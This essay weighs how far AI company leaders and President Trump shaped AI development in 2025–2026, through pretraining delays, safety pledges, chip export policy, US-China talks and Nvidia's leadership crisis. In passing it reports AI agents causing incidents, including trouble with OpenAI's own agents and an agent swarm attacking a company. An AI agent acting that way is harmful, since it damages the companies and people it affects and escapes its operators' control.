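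Anthropic's main pause came later, when it put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reported the delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it, and that six weeks is a lot when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

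Anthropic's delay was probably real, though outsiders can't tell how much the company lost by it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The company also released new models in September and November. But its share prospectus, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could have had legal consequences.

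### Conviction, commercial interest or involvement

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a January essay in which Amodei warned that superhuman AI could do civilisation-scale damage. He already held that belief in January, so it can't by itself explain why he called for a slowdown in September. He says circumstances had changed. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about later dangers.

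The other leaders' stated beliefs are a poor guide to what they did. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. According to the New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, he favoured regulation in 2023, had softened his position by mid-2025, and returned to caution after the attack on Hugging Face. Musk backed a call for a six-month halt in 2023 and founded xAI the same year.

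Amodei and Altman were in the most similar positions. Both their companies had caused incidents, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives their best models the same score in November. Their characters seem very different. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises Kevin Roose's portraits of Amodei as a man who thinks he is building the bomb and must finish it before reckless people do, and of Altman as a salesman who wants to grow as fast as possible. Yet they made the same commitment on the same day, which suggests that their situation mattered more than their characters. Altman was replying to Amodei, so the two decisions weren't independent, but he also said OpenAI had been discussing a slower pace for weeks.

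Musk and Zuckerberg were in similar positions too. Each controls his company, and each is behind Anthropic and OpenAI in what Parekh calls a two-horse race. Either could catch up if the leaders slowed down, yet Musk supported a slowdown and Zuckerberg opposed it. This looks like a real difference between the two men. Zuckerberg, for example, thinks the greater danger is a few companies controlling AI. But Musk's post didn't commit xAI to anything, so it is weak evidence that the company would behave differently under Zuckerberg.

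Commercial interest explains Huang's position better than the others', because a slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. For the others, it is compatible with opposite positions. A leading company might want rules that preserve its lead, or it might oppose them because they reduce its revenue. Either response will look like self-interest unless someone predicts beforehand which to expect.

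Direct involvement in an incident predicts the pauses fairly well. OpenAI had the most serious incident and announced the broadest pauses, which followed trouble with its own agents. If Amodei is right that no incident prompted Anthropic's November delay, it fits this pattern less well, and his convictions may have played a larger part.

Leaders may have more freedom over how their AI behaves than over how fast they build it. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei has said people should hand some life-critical decisions to AI once it is much better at them, while Altman stresses that people should keep control of the future. Anthropic says that Amodei has often argued for human control, and that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants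 developers to remove speculation about AI consciousness from training documents, and criticises Anthropic for including it. A company could probably take either side in these disputes without falling behind its competitors.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Four weeks after Amodei's January warning, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei was still in charge and still worried, so competition is a more likely explanation than a loss of concern.

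Despite competition, Anthropic could have paused and accepted falling behind, but its strategy makes that unattractive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He says this works best for the leading company, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this is a bad tradeoff if even the best company's practices are inadequate.

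The November essay gives a rough indication of how much competition matters. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, but it wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. The gap suggests that Anthropic is willing to accept much more delay if its competitors have to accept it too. However, part of the gap may reflect a wish to slow rivals down, and Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment.

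### American policy before and after January 2025

On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as US president. AI technology and China's power did not change that day, so policies that changed immediately probably changed because of the new government.

The fate of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI depended heavily on which party won the 2024 election, and probably much less on Trump himself. The order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Kamala Harris, Biden's vice-president, would almost certainly have kept it if she had won. But another Republican president would probably have revoked it too, because the party's 2024 platform had promised to.

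Trump probably made more difference to chip sales. Biden's government stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to China in 2022, and later tightened the limits. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip than Biden's rules had allowed, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Several Republicans in Congress wanted stricter limits, so another president from the same party might well have refused.

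Even Trump's policy changed. His government tightened the restrictions again in November 2026, days before he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* attributes the new limits to divisions inside the administration and reports that the agencies led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio helped draft them.

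The last column of the table is a judgement about what another Republican would have done.

| Policy | Under Biden | Under Trump | Under another Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of safety tests | Required from 2023 | Requirement revoked on first day | Probably revoked |
| Advanced chips for China | Increasingly restricted | Some sales allowed, then new limits | Probably fewer sales |
| Companies' safety promises | Voluntary | Voluntary | Probably voluntary |
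| Domestic industry | Subsidies for chip factories, federal land for data centres | Government stake in Intel, federal land for data centres | Support in some form |
| Talks with China on AI | Began in 2024 | Expanded in 2026 | Uncertain |

Biden and Trump both treated China as a rival in AI and helped American companies build chip factories and data centres. Waltz would have expected this, but his theory doesn't explain why Biden required safety reports and Trump didn't.

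The comparison becomes less reliable for later decisions. No swarm of AI agents attacked a company while Biden was in office, so nobody knows how he would have responded to one.

### The White House accord and the talks with China

In mid-September 2026 Trump rejected the executives' calls for limits and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). The six included Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had argued against new rules.

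The accord has no legal force, so Trump could sign it without giving up his opposition to regulation. Biden obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies in July 2023. Neither president got Congress to pass a general law on AI safety. The similarity suggests voluntary promises are the easiest response for any president when companies want fewer obligations and Congress is slow or divided.

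A few days before the accord, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Yet Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump opposed worldwide rules at the same gathering of leaders.

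This goes further than Biden did, but in the same direction. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. So two presidents with very different views on regulation both found reasons to talk to China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the talks should prevent misunderstandings, and that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

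The Chinese government seems to think that Trump himself makes a difference. Xi broke decades of precedent by meeting him at the airport, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that Trump was "Xi's best option" for preventing more export controls. Chinese officials could be wrong, but they know a lot about the alternatives to Trump and have reason to judge them carefully.

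### Nvidia without Jensen Huang

Nvidia was without its chief executive for 11 days in November 2026. Orton (2026) writes in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Huang resigned after reports of affairs, including one with a woman whom American officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily.

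The board at first refused to take Huang back. Trump, who is close to him, publicly called for his return. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that Vice-President JD Vance helped make the case to the directors, and that the administration assured the company there were no national security concerns. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Trump said, "I believe my intervention was very important."

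He was probably right. Mint's *Jensen Huang is back at Nvidia as CEO* reports that the board had said only days earlier that it wasn't considering Huang's return. A president who wasn't friends with him might have left the matter to the directors, particularly while Congress was investigating.

Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31% that day, to about $165. Investors welcomed the news, but not necessarily because they thought Kress would run the company badly. They may also have been relieved that Nvidia had ended a dispute with the president. Eleven days was far too short to show whether the company would have made different decisions without Huang.

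### What gives a leader more or less room

Control of voting shares gives a leader more freedom to act. Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta although he owns only about an eighth of the company, so other shareholders can't remove him for moving too fast or too slowly. Nvidia's directors had the legal power to keep Huang out but gave way to the White House, much as OpenAI's directors had given way to staff and Microsoft in 2023. A weak board can therefore protect a chief executive, but it can also let someone outside the company decide.

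Secrecy also helps leaders act alone, whether they want to be careful or reckless. Rivals and regulators can't object to a training run they don't know about. Evaluators with the same access as employees would reduce this freedom, so Anthropic's first step matters even though it doesn't slow anything down.

Short decision times give more power to whoever is in charge at that moment. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government could reassure the other if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems. An official might have to decide quickly whether the intrusion was a deliberate attack, as Petrov did in 1983, and a working hotline would let that official ask the other government.

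A company or country with a technical lead can slow down for a while without falling behind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump feels freer to talk to China because he is confident America is ahead. But Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, and he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, an American slowdown that delayed progress by a year would use up even a 12-month lead.

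Amodei proposes also slowing China by limiting its access to chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years, so America probably needs an agreement with China. If he is right, no chief executive or president can reduce the risks that far alone.

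Investors seem to have constrained Anthropic less than one might expect. The company listed its shares on 19 November, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion. It warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. On the morning that news of its six-week delay spread, the shares rose by about 7%, though index funds also had to buy them that day. That delay was short, and investors might react differently to a year-long one.

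Employees can influence a company in either direction. OpenAI's staff forced Altman's return in 2023, but by 2026 the company was rethinking its safety strategies partly because of employees' fears, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practices.

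The law can prevent leaders from acting together even when they agree. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI down. The plaintiffs rely on the leaders' public statements. Amodei had written that some coordination would need an exemption from competition law, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

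### Hook's categories today

In Hook's terms, eventful people redirect events, and event-making people do so through exceptional ability. Amodei's decisions in 2026 probably had some effect, since OpenAI matched his commitment on evaluators within hours, and he says the White House accord recommended similar steps. But OpenAI was already discussing a slower pace, his company delayed pretraining by only about six weeks, and his co-founders would probably have made similar decisions in his place.

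On this evidence, Amodei's actions in 2026 don't yet make him eventful in Hook's sense. His earlier work on GPT-3 and the founding of Anthropic give him a better claim, and both did take unusual ability. If they turn out to have changed how safely people developed AI, he would be event-making.

Trump's actions in 2025 and 2026 give him a stronger claim to be eventful. His decision to allow H200 sales and his campaign to bring back Huang both went against the wishes of others who had a say, and another Republican president might have done neither. Whether the chip sales changed the course of events depends on how much they helped Chinese developers, which isn't yet clear.

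Even if they did, Trump would probably be eventful rather than event-making for approving the chip sale, as Peter III was when he took Russia out of the Seven Years' War. Hook's distinction depends on what an action required, not on the person's general ability, and approving a chip sale mainly required being president.
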